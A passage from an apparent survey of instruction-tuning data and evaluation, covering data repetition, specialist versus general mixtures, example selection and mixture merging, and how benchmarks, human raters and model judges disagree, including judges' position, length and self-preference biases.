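Developers of open models keep using more data. Olmo 3's two instruction mixtures each have more than two million examples, and Rufus-Air (2026) has nine million. Chang and colleagues planned three passes through Rufus-Air and saved the model every 100 steps. The training loss dropped each time the data began to repeat, from 0.42 at the end of the first pass to 0.34 at the end of the third. But scores on contest mathematics, science questions and instruction following levelled off during the first pass, so the developers continued with a version saved after about 1.6 passes. The later fall in loss probably came more from the model memorising repeated examples than from its skills improving.

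The plateau suggests that a model trained on a smaller sample of Rufus-Air might have done nearly as well on those tests. The developers didn't track tool use during this stage, so the plateau doesn't show whether the agent tasks, which make up much of the mixture, had also stopped helping.

### Do general mixtures beat specialist data?

Feuer and colleagues make a second claim, that broad training beats specialist datasets even in the specialists' own fields. Their comparison includes these models, all built on Llama 3 8B, with 95% margins of error:

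| Training data | Type | Examples | Coding | Mathematics | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | General | 3.0 million | 18.3 ± 6.9 | 13.8 ± 2.1 | 39.0 ± 1.6 |
| Bagel | General | 4.0 million | 18.6 ± 6.9 | 10.7 ± 1.7 | 39.2 ± 1.6 |
| Numina-CoT | Mathematics | 860,000 | 5.3 ± 3.7 | 13.0 ± 2.0 | 29.2 ± 1.4 |
| MetaMath | Mathematics | 400,000 | 12.6 ± 5.6 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 32.2 ± 1.4 |
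| Replete Coder | Coding | 2.8 million | 5.3 ± 3.7 | 7.3 ± 1.3 | 35.4 ± 1.5 |
| Code Llama 3 | Coding | 800,000 | 9.3 ± 5.1 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 27.1 ± 1.4 |
| FLAN | Language tasks | 1.9 million | 4.0 ± 3.1 | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 34.1 ± 1.5 |

The claim holds for general language tasks and probably for coding, but not for mathematics. There, Numina-CoT scores higher than Bagel and within the margin of error of Llama 3 Instruct, using less than a third as much data as either general model.

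The general models also had advantages unrelated to breadth. Both had more training examples than any of the specialists, and both had undergone preference training. Replete Coder is the most informative specialist because it had almost as many examples as Llama 3 Instruct but still did much worse at coding. A large amount of narrow data was evidently not enough, but either poor quality or a lack of variety could explain that.

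In the Tülu 3 ablations, specialist data clearly improved the skill it targeted when it was part of a broad mixture, and it did little harm to other skills. This suggests that developers don't have to choose between specialist and broad data unless they have very little computing power.

### Selecting examples from a large pool

If a small part of a dataset provides most of the benefit, developers could save time by finding the best part. Many selection methods score each example for quality or difficulty. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADS*, instead try to cover as many different kinds of request as possible, using a model's internal activity to tell them apart. They applied their method to GPT4-Alpaca:

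1. They ran every request through a small tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each token.
2. For each token and layer, they listed the neurons with an activation above 1, from strongest to weakest. Only about 0.3% of activations are that high. The list serves as a tag for whatever feature of the text the model has responded to.
3. They kept the tags from five of the model's 28 layers, chosen because they had more strong activations than the layers around them, and discarded rare tags as noise.
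4. They combined each remaining tag with its highest activation, rounded to one decimal place, to form a pattern. For each pattern, they selected the request that contained it and had the most different tags overall.

Suppose a request to write and explain a sorting function has patterns 1, 2 and 3, a request to sort a short list has patterns 1 and 2, and a question about a composer has pattern 4. The method selects the first request for patterns 1 to 3 and the third for pattern 4. It drops the second because the first already covers both its patterns. Longer requests tend to have more patterns because they have more tokens, so the method probably favours long requests as well as varied ones.

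Training Llama-2-7B on the selected 15% gave scores averaging 5.1% higher than training on the whole dataset. When the researchers used a larger model to make the selection, the gain was 5.3%, and for Llama-3-8B it was 2.3%. These are relative changes, which make small differences between low scores look large. The biggest contribution to the 5.3% gain came from HumanEval, where the score rose from 15.6% to 17.4%, or three more problems out of 164.

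The main comparison includes seven other selection methods but lacks an important baseline, a random 15% of the data. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested popular methods across different datasets, selection sizes and benchmarks, and found that they often failed to beat random selection consistently. Selecting the data could also cost more than training on all of it. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) similarly found that almost no method clearly beat random selection on two datasets of about a million examples each. In those experiments, variety mattered more than quality, and choosing longer examples worked better than using more elaborate measures of quality.

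Selection can work when developers know which skills they want. Ivison and colleagues tested selection methods on pools of millions of examples collected for Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. Most methods did no better with a larger pool. RDS+ improved as the pool grew and beat the other methods by at least 2 points on average. It selects examples that a language model represents internally in much the same way as sample questions from the target task. General quality scores are not tied to a target task, which may be why they so often do no better than random selection.

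### Finding the proportions

After choosing datasets, developers must decide how much of each to use. Training a full-sized model on every plausible combination would take a lot of compute, so several recipes from 2026 use substitutes that need less.

*Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) reports ablations on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with curves fitted to show how each category of data affected the results. Instruction tuning was then divided into two stages, the first with a wide variety of requests and the second with much more mathematics and code. Results from small models don't always hold for larger ones, though, since ShareGPT affected the 7B and 13B LLaMA models differently.

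Another shortcut is to average the weights of models that have already been trained. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, start with one base model and train a separate branch for each skill. They then combine the branches:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k \alpha_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_k$ are the weights of the base model and of branch $k$, and the shares $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. If training has changed the weights only a little, a merge with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 should behave roughly like a model trained on 70% of the first kind of data and 30% of the second. Developers can therefore test many proportions without training a new model for each.

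The approximation fails when the branches have moved too far apart. Kim and colleagues merged a mathematics branch of Qwen3-4B with a coding branch, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50% as the coding branch's share increased. No intermediate share gave good results in both skills. When each branch was instead trained on 70% of its own data and 30% of the other's, the merged models did well in both skills across a wide range of shares.

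Their full method repeats this process over several rounds. Each round starts from the best merge of the previous round, and the test results set the next training mixtures. For example, suppose that among the first-round merges that don't lower the coding score, the best for mathematics has shares of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.2 for code. The mathematics branch then trains on 80% mathematics and 20% code in the next round.

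Proportions also interact with training time. Kim and colleagues found that mathematics, coding and instruction following stopped improving after different numbers of steps. *mSFT* (2026) focuses on this problem. It points out that leading open models train on every part of a mixture for the same number of passes, so they may overfit some parts while still learning from others. The paper proposes searching for the best stopping point for each dataset and argues that the extra computation is negligible, because instruction tuning takes only about 0.01% of all the computing power used to train a model. That is a good argument for a company that pretrains its own models, but for a university group that downloads a base model, instruction tuning may be most of the computing it does, and a search that needs several full runs could take more computing power than it has.

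## Do preference judgements rank models as benchmarks do?

Benchmarks and preference judgements often rank models in roughly the same order when the models differ in size or base model. The rankings can be very different when only the instruction data differ, although they should be roughly the same if both measure general quality.

### Win rates for the twelve datasets

AlpacaEval's 805 requests come from five earlier test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from OpenAssistant, 156 from the Koala model, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness tests and 80 from Vicuna. Wang and colleagues scored each tuned model by how often GPT-4 preferred its answers on these requests to Davinci-003's. They left out the base models because they follow instructions poorly without special prompting.

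The paper's average for each model includes the win rate as one of six scores, so it can't show whether win rates agree with benchmarks. The averages here use only the five benchmarks. LLaMA 13B averages (44.2 + 40.0 + 41.9 + 47.8 + 23.7) / 5 = 39.5 when trained on CoT and (46.9 + 16.5 + 38.8 + 23.5 + 36.6) / 5 = 32.5 when trained on GPT4-Alpaca, compared with 33.6 for the base model. CoT raised the average by about 6 points, and GPT4-Alpaca lowered it by about 1. Yet the CoT model won 6.0% of its comparisons with Davinci-003, and the GPT4-Alpaca model won 63.1%.

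| Training data | Average of five benchmarks | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT mixture | 42.9 | 56.5 |
| Human mixture | 40.1 | 35.0 |
| CoT | 39.5 | 6.0 |
| ShareGPT | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| FLAN v2 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| Dolly | 33.9 | 13.7 |
| None (base model) | 33.6 | – |
| Code-Alpaca | 32.9 | 15.8 |
| OpenAssistant | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 32.5 | 63.1 |
| Baize | 30.9 | 21.9 |
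| Unnatural Instructions | 30.6 | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | 30.4 | 21.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 25.2 | 5.0 |
| SuperNI | 24.3 | 4.2 |

Including the win rate changes which single dataset looks best. ShareGPT leads the paper's average, which includes the win rate, with 42.0 to CoT's 33.9, but CoT leads on the benchmarks alone.

Across the twelve single datasets, the correlation between win rate and benchmark average is only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. But the average hides large differences between the benchmarks:

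| Benchmark | Correlation with win rate |
|---|---|
| HumanEval pass@10 | 0.72 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.38 |
| MMLU | 0.21 |
| GSM8K | 0.18 |
| TyDiQA | −0.82 |

With twelve models, a correlation between about -0.6 and 0.6 could easily be due to chance, and only the correlations for HumanEval and TyDiQA fall outside that range. TyDiQA penalises long answers, and the models with high win rates are mostly those that learned from long answers, so some of the disagreement comes from how TyDiQA is scored. Without TyDiQA, the correlation between win rate and benchmark average rises to 0.54.

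Large disagreements remain even over the other four benchmarks. CoT averages 37.5, ShareGPT 37.7 and GPT4-Alpaca 34.7, so CoT and ShareGPT score almost the same but are 64 points apart in win rate. The judge isn't necessarily wrong about that gap. CoT consists of older test questions answered in a few steps, which prepares a model poorly for requests such as drafting an email, and none of the five benchmarks tests that kind of writing.

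Win rates agreed much better with benchmarks when the base model changed and the data stayed the same. These are four base models of about 7 billion parameters after training on the human and GPT mixture:

| Base model | Average of five benchmarks | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.2 | 48.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26.7 | 23.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 21.4 | 25.9 |

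Only Pythia and OPT change places between the two rankings, and the difference between their win rates is small enough to be chance. But in preference judgements, the choice of training data can outweigh a large difference in model size. The 13B model trained on ShareGPT had a higher win rate than the 65B model trained on the mixture (70.5% against 61.8%, a gap of almost four standard errors), although the 65B model was 19 points ahead on the benchmarks.

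### What the correlation with unique tokens can prove

Wang and colleagues found that the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers (counting each different token once per answer) predicted win rates far better than the benchmarks did. For the 13B models, its correlation with win rate was 0.96.

They then tried a dummy judge, a program that ignores quality and awards each comparison to the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than those from GPT-4's judgements but followed them closely, accounting for 91% of their variation across the models. The researchers conclude that the number of unique tokens strongly influences GPT-4's choices but is not the only influence.

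Even a correlation of 0.96 doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewards length itself. The number of unique tokens isn't quite the same as length, since a model that repeats itself writes more without adding unique tokens. More importantly, the datasets that teach long answers differ from the others in many other ways. GPT4-Alpaca's answers are two and a half times as long as Alpaca's, but they also come from a stronger model. A short answer can also be worse because it is short. If a user asks for five names for a bakery and a model trained on one-word answers gives one, a sensible judge will prefer an answer that gives all five.

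Win rates also rose with model size when the data stayed the same. For the human mixture, they were 28.7% at 7B, 35.0% at 13B, 38.3% at 30B and 43.4% at 65B. If the four models learned to write answers of similar length, as one would expect, something besides length must also have affected GPT-4's judgements. Separating the effects of length and quality requires an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed.

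### What the expert raters preferred

The 18 expert raters in the same study compared models' answers to the 332 requests in the Self-Instruct and Vicuna parts of AlpacaEval. Each comparison paired the 65B model trained on the human and GPT mixture with ChatGPT, the 7B model trained on the same mixture, or a 65B model trained on the human mixture.

| Comparison | Raters preferred | AlpacaEval win rates | Benchmark averages |
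|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and 65B, human and GPT mixture | ChatGPT | 83.6 and 61.8 | 70.1 and 55.7 |
| 65B and 7B, both human and GPT mixture | 65B | 61.8 and 48.6 | 55.7 and 36.2 |
| 65B, human and GPT mixture, and 65B, human mixture | Human and GPT mixture | 61.8 and 43.4 | 55.7 and 55.6 |

The paper's abstract says that human and model preferences fail to reflect differences in ability that show up on benchmarks, but its main text says that the human results largely agree with AlpacaEval and the benchmarks. The main text is right about the comparisons with ChatGPT and with the 7B model, because all three measures give the same order.

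The two 65B models have almost equal benchmark averages, and the one trained only on human-written data is slightly ahead on every benchmark except coding, four of the five. The raters nevertheless preferred the model that had also learned from GPT answers. Their preference differs from the benchmark ranking, but it doesn't show that they overlooked a difference in ability, because the models' averages barely differ. The GPT answers may have taught the model to handle everyday requests in ways that people find more useful.

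As evidence, Wang and colleagues compare the 7B model trained on the larger mixture with the 65B model trained on human data. The 7B model came out ahead in pairwise evaluation, but the 65B model did better when raters marked each answer on its own as acceptable or not. An acceptable answer had to address the request, contain no significant errors and avoid repetition. The 65B model also did better on the benchmarks, scoring 60.0% on GSM8K, for example, compared with 25.0% for the 7B model.

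However, the pairwise result came from GPT-4, which compared each model only with Davinci-003, not with the other model. The win rates were 48.6% and 43.4%, a difference of about two standard errors. No person compared the two models directly. The case is therefore evidence that a model judge's win rates can conflict with people's verdicts on single answers, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that people's own pairwise preferences miss such differences.

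The raters were also less consistent when comparing answers. On about 120 items that two people rated, they agreed 84% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement on comparisons averaged 0.72, with Wang and colleagues giving one point if both raters made the same choice and half a point if only one called a tie. Random choices between a win, a loss and a tie would average 0.56. The researchers warn that human evaluations with few examples may be unreliable for this reason.

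### Crowd workers and the imitation models

Gudibande and colleagues found a larger disagreement between human ratings and benchmarks. They hired 71 crowd workers to compare their best ShareGPT-Mix model with ChatGPT on 255 requests, taking the majority verdict of three raters for each pair. The workers judged about 70% of the model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on Natural Questions, as described earlier, the same kind of training had increased ChatGPT's lead.

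The 70% figure counts ties as well as wins, so a model that won 20% of its comparisons, tied 50% and lost 30% would reach it despite losing more often than it won. The researchers had also removed requests about coding and those in other languages, because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. Such requests made up about 30% of a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests. Errors in code or translation therefore couldn't count against the model in these ratings.

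The trends in the human ratings are more informative than their level. As Gudibande and colleagues added more ChatGPT conversations, up to 150 million tokens, the ratings soon stopped rising, and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. When they used larger base models, both the ratings and the benchmark scores rose. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. The human ratings and benchmark scores thus broadly matched on which changes helped, but differed on how close the models had come to ChatGPT.

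### Correlations between leaderboards

In the 2023 studies, researchers tested models they had trained themselves. Feuer and colleagues instead compared the scores of eight leading models on four public leaderboards. Two, LiveBench and HELM, are collections of benchmarks with known answers. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question and vote for one of two anonymous models' answers. On Arena-Hard, a judge model compares each model's answers to 500 difficult requests with those of a fixed reference model.

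Eight models are very few for measuring a correlation, and the paper gives no margins of error. An approximate 95% interval comes from transforming the correlation $r$ between $n$ pairs of scores:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The correlation $r$ between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena is 0.81, so $z$ is 1.13, with a standard error of 0.45. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.25 to 2.00, which converts back to correlations between 0.25 and 0.96.

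| Leaderboards | What is compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, HELM | Two sets of benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena | Model judge and people | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM, Chatbot Arena | Benchmarks and people | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench, Chatbot Arena | Benchmarks and people | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench, Arena-Hard | Benchmarks and model judge | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
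| HELM, Arena-Hard | Benchmarks and model judge | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that preference scores agree with one another but only weakly with benchmarks. The estimates fit that conclusion, but the intervals are too wide to establish it, since a true correlation of 0.75 would be compatible with all six results. Leading models have similar abilities, so small quirks of each test have a large effect on their ranking. The same leaderboards would probably agree better across a wider range of models.

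### Preference training and judge scores

A controlled experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. Feuer and colleagues took the models tuned on the Tülu mixture, Magpie and UltraChat, whose benchmark scores appeared earlier, and gave all three preference training by DPO on the same data. They measured scores on their collection of benchmarks and on Arena-Hard before and after:

| Instruction data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
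|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The scores already conflict before preference training. On Arena-Hard, the datasets rank in exactly the reverse of their order for instruction following and safety, and Magpie scores four times as high as the Tülu mixture. Anyone choosing by Arena-Hard alone would pick the dataset with the lowest scores for following instructions.

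Preference training then sharply raised the judge's scores, nearly tripling the Tülu model's and more than doubling the Magpie model's. World knowledge fell in all three cases by more than its margin of error, which is 0.5 points for each score. Changes in instruction following were all smaller than their margin of about 3.5 points. Safety was a partial exception, because the Magpie model gained 5 points.

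Arena-Hard points and benchmark points aren't directly comparable, so the sizes of the changes matter less than the fact that judge scores rose while knowledge scores fell. The rise is unsurprising, since preference training teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that a judge picks.

Four other preference-training methods gave a similar result for UltraChat. Arena-Hard scores ended between 10.6 and 15.7, while no benchmark score rose by more than 1.5 points. The exact Arena-Hard gain is uncertain because the paper lists the UltraChat model's starting score as 9.2 in one place and 4.4 in another.

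Preference training can raise benchmark scores as well as preference win rates. In Tülu 3, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 21 points and the GSM8K score by 8. How much benchmark scores improve along with win rates probably depends on the preference data and the starting model.

### Where later studies find agreement

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that preference judgements and benchmarks agree. It compares scores on 160 benchmarks with the judgements of more than 2,000 people on over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human evaluations, and the paper suggests that cheap automatic tests can predict what people will prefer.

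But the study covered only four models, all chat versions of Llama 2. With four models, two unrelated measures would have a correlation above 0.5 about a quarter of the time. These models also differ mainly in size, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. The result supports the pattern from 2023, in which human judgements and benchmarks both separate stronger base models from weaker ones, but it is weak evidence about models of the same size with different training data. Even among these four models, three of the human evaluations, including those for safety and for dishonesty under adversarial questioning, were negatively correlated with the benchmarks, and two others were uncorrelated with them.

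Model judges don't always reproduce human rankings either. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to judge 22 recent models on 750 requests from a newer version of Arena-Hard. They used each model in turn as the fixed reference and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.48, so DeepSeek-V3 and the human voters ordered about 74% of pairs the same way on average.

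This figure changed with the choice of reference model. The rankings agreed on 66% of pairs with OpenAI's o3 as the reference and on 79% with Qwen3 32B. The o3 model beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those comparisons give little information about how the others rank. A very weak reference causes the same problem when it loses to every other model. Wang and colleagues had raised a related concern that comparing models against Davinci-003 might favour those that happened to avoid its particular faults.

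Most of the disagreement with people, however, came from the judge rather than the choice of reference. The rankings based on a single reference ordered about 95% of model pairs the same way as a ranking in which DeepSeek-V3 compared every model with every other. Better references can therefore bring a judge's ranking closer to its full ranking, but they can't remove the difference between that judge and the public.

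*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 comparison of datasets. In this experiment, ten AI models each had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model, with about 30 billion parameters, into an assistant, using data and methods they chose themselves. All ten used public instruction data, and six added preference training. Since they all started from the same base model, their results differ only because of post-training.

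On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own tuned version each new model had closed. A model halfway between the two scores 50. Each model's overall progress is its median score over twelve benchmarks. For the human ratings, visitors to a conference and a website voted between two anonymous answers.

Progress on the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings. For ten models, the same calculation as before gives an interval from about 0.2 to 0.93, so there is probably some real agreement, but its strength is uncertain. As in the 2023 data, the agreement varied greatly between tests. WildBench, a set of chat requests, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, but a model judge scores it, so this is agreement between two kinds of preference. Competition mathematics had no clear relation to the ratings, and the model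 with the best score on AIME 2026 ranked eighth of ten among voters. That contest has only 30 problems, so its ranking is noisy. People who ask everyday questions also have little chance to notice skill at contest mathematics.

Huang and colleagues then gave each AI model the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the human ratings, adjusted for answer length and formatting. The median gain was 28 points, enough to raise an assistant's expected share of the votes from 50% to 54%. The median change in benchmark progress was only 2 points, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.19. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, but there was no sign that the assistants that improved most in human ratings also improved most on benchmarks.

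Changes in two of the assistants complicate the comparison. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained most in the human ratings, moving from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 points behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mainly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs could read.

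## Why do human and model judges miss errors?

A judge can prefer a wrong answer because it missed the error, or because it detected the error but gave more weight to something else. Model judges also have biases unrelated to quality, such as favouring whichever answer comes second. These causes need different remedies, so researchers have tried to separate them by experiment.

### Checking takes time and knowledge

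Gudibande and colleagues give an example of an error that is easy to miss. They asked ChatGPT and a model trained on its conversations how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE adjusts a model according to the total reward from a whole attempt, which depends a lot on luck. Actor-critic methods make these adjustments less noisy by adding a critic, a component that estimates how much reward to expect. ChatGPT's answer included this point. The other model's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but it wrongly described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action. The standard method has no critic. The researchers judged the second answer completely inaccurate.

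A rater who doesn't know the subject sees two tidy, confident answers and would have to read up on it to spot an error in either. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that crowd workers without expertise or much time may miss such errors. We can't tell from one chosen example how often this happens.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how a confident tone affects error-spotting. They used hidden instructions to make five models answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers then marked answers that contained factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the percentages of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

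| Tone requested | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The workers reported the fewest errors in authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers found errors at eleven times the workers' rate in these answers, but at less than twice the workers' rate in cautious ones.

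The researchers' percentages imply only 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But the 22-point gap for authoritative answers is about four standard errors, so the workers almost certainly missed many errors in those answers.

Model judges read faster than people, but they too can lack the knowledge needed to spot errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal body, and the grades another model gave them differed substantially from the expert committee's.

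### One verdict for several qualities

A single score also hides how much weight a judge gives to each quality. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another group rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, far more than factual errors did.

The second group hadn't been looking for errors, so its members may have missed them rather than forgiven them. The first group also gave overall ratings after marking errors, and those ratings followed the errors more closely. Asking people to look for specific faults apparently changes their overall ratings.

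The overall impression of an answer also affects how people judge its separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different request. The workers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's claims less true.

To test which qualities most affect a model judge's decisions, Feuer and colleagues made four altered versions of their highest-scoring model's answers to the Arena-Hard requests. For one version, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand, for example by changing a claim that a condition always held to a claim that it never did. For the other three, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers under instructions to keep every factual claim. GPT-4o-mini also acted as the judge, with a prompt that listed correctness among its criteria.

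| Change to every answer | Loss of the original score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

If the original score had been 40, the wrong answers would have scored about 35, the short ones 15 and the sarcastic ones less than 2.

Because the researchers controlled the changes, this is good evidence that tone and length can affect a judge's score much more than a serious error. But the changes weren't equally large, since sarcasm affected every sentence and the error affected only one claim. The experiment also can't show whether the judge missed the errors or gave them little weight, and a stronger judge might have caught more of them.

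Feuer and colleagues also report that judges' style scores correlate almost perfectly with their overall scores. The judges rated each model's answers on five criteria as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

This is weaker evidence than the altered answers because the same judge gave both scores. A judge that liked an answer for its content might then rate its style highly too, just as Hosking's workers found more factual errors in irrelevant answers. The correlation would be the same whether style determined the overall verdict or the verdict determined the style score. Telling these apart requires measuring style independently or changing only the style.

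### Position and chance

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has preferred a different answer each time.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the judges had to choose a winner, GPT-OSS-120b's preference flipped on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1's on 53%. Choosing at random would give 50%. The summaries were similar in length and content, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for answers of clearly different quality.

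In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. Zarei and colleagues think judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports that explanation. It compares four judges' verdicts with the reference labels in JudgeBench, a test for model judges. Verdicts that stayed the same after a swap matched the reference labels 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 47% to 51% for verdicts that flipped, which is about what guessing would give. Discarding the flipped verdicts would therefore remove many guesses, but at least 31% of the remaining verdicts would still disagree with the reference labels.

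Judges differ greatly in how strongly they favour one answer position over the other. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

Some flips would occur even without a swap. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes repeated, identical calls to two judges at settings meant to remove randomness. One judge changed its verdict at least once on about 21% of the items and the other on about 7.5%. A study of position bias should therefore also repeat the original order to measure how much of the flipping is noise.

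### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra words add. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When they had the models revise each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

Bias explains only part of the original 74%, because a longer summary can include more of the article. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests length and content separately. In one test, judges compare an answer with a padded version that contains no new facts. In the other, they compare a complete answer with a shortened version that is missing content. Claude slightly preferred the answers without padding and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. All five judges could recognise the more complete answer.

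Some judges penalise length instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) covers reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Given a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem, an older reward model based on DeBERTa chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the right solution was longer and 49.5% when it was shorter. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI had the opposite bias, choosing correctly 56.2% of the time when the right solution was longer and 81.2% when it was shorter. Either bias leads a judge to miss errors in answers of the length it prefers.

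### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality deserves. A judge that often ranks its own answers first isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be the best.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For an answer by model $j$, the bias is

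$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

where $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives the answer and 1 is the best rank. If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most, by 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B least, by 0.32. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so it probably doesn't depend on recognising a name. A doubling in answer length was also associated with a rise of 1.31 places in these rankings.

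This measure shows that a model rates its own answers more favourably than the other judges do, but it can't show who is right. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers. A model that favours detailed references, for example, will include them in its own answers and reward them in any model's answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for that kind of alternative. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer when a competitor's was better, then replaced its answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance. It apparently couldn't judge those questions well, whoever had written the answers.

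Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and found that this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and most of the judges were older and weaker than those Ansari's group used.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in summaries, and *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern among its judges. Evaluators therefore need to measure self-preference for each judge and task rather than assume it is constant.

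GPT-4 judged the 2023 comparison of twelve datasets, and it had also written the answers in GPT4-Alpaca. If GPT-4 favours its own style, it may also favour a model trained to imitate that style. None of these experiments tests this directly.

### How consistently do judges assess safety?

On safety, judges may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o-mini's responses to two groups of requests. One group asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and the other concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement expected by chance.

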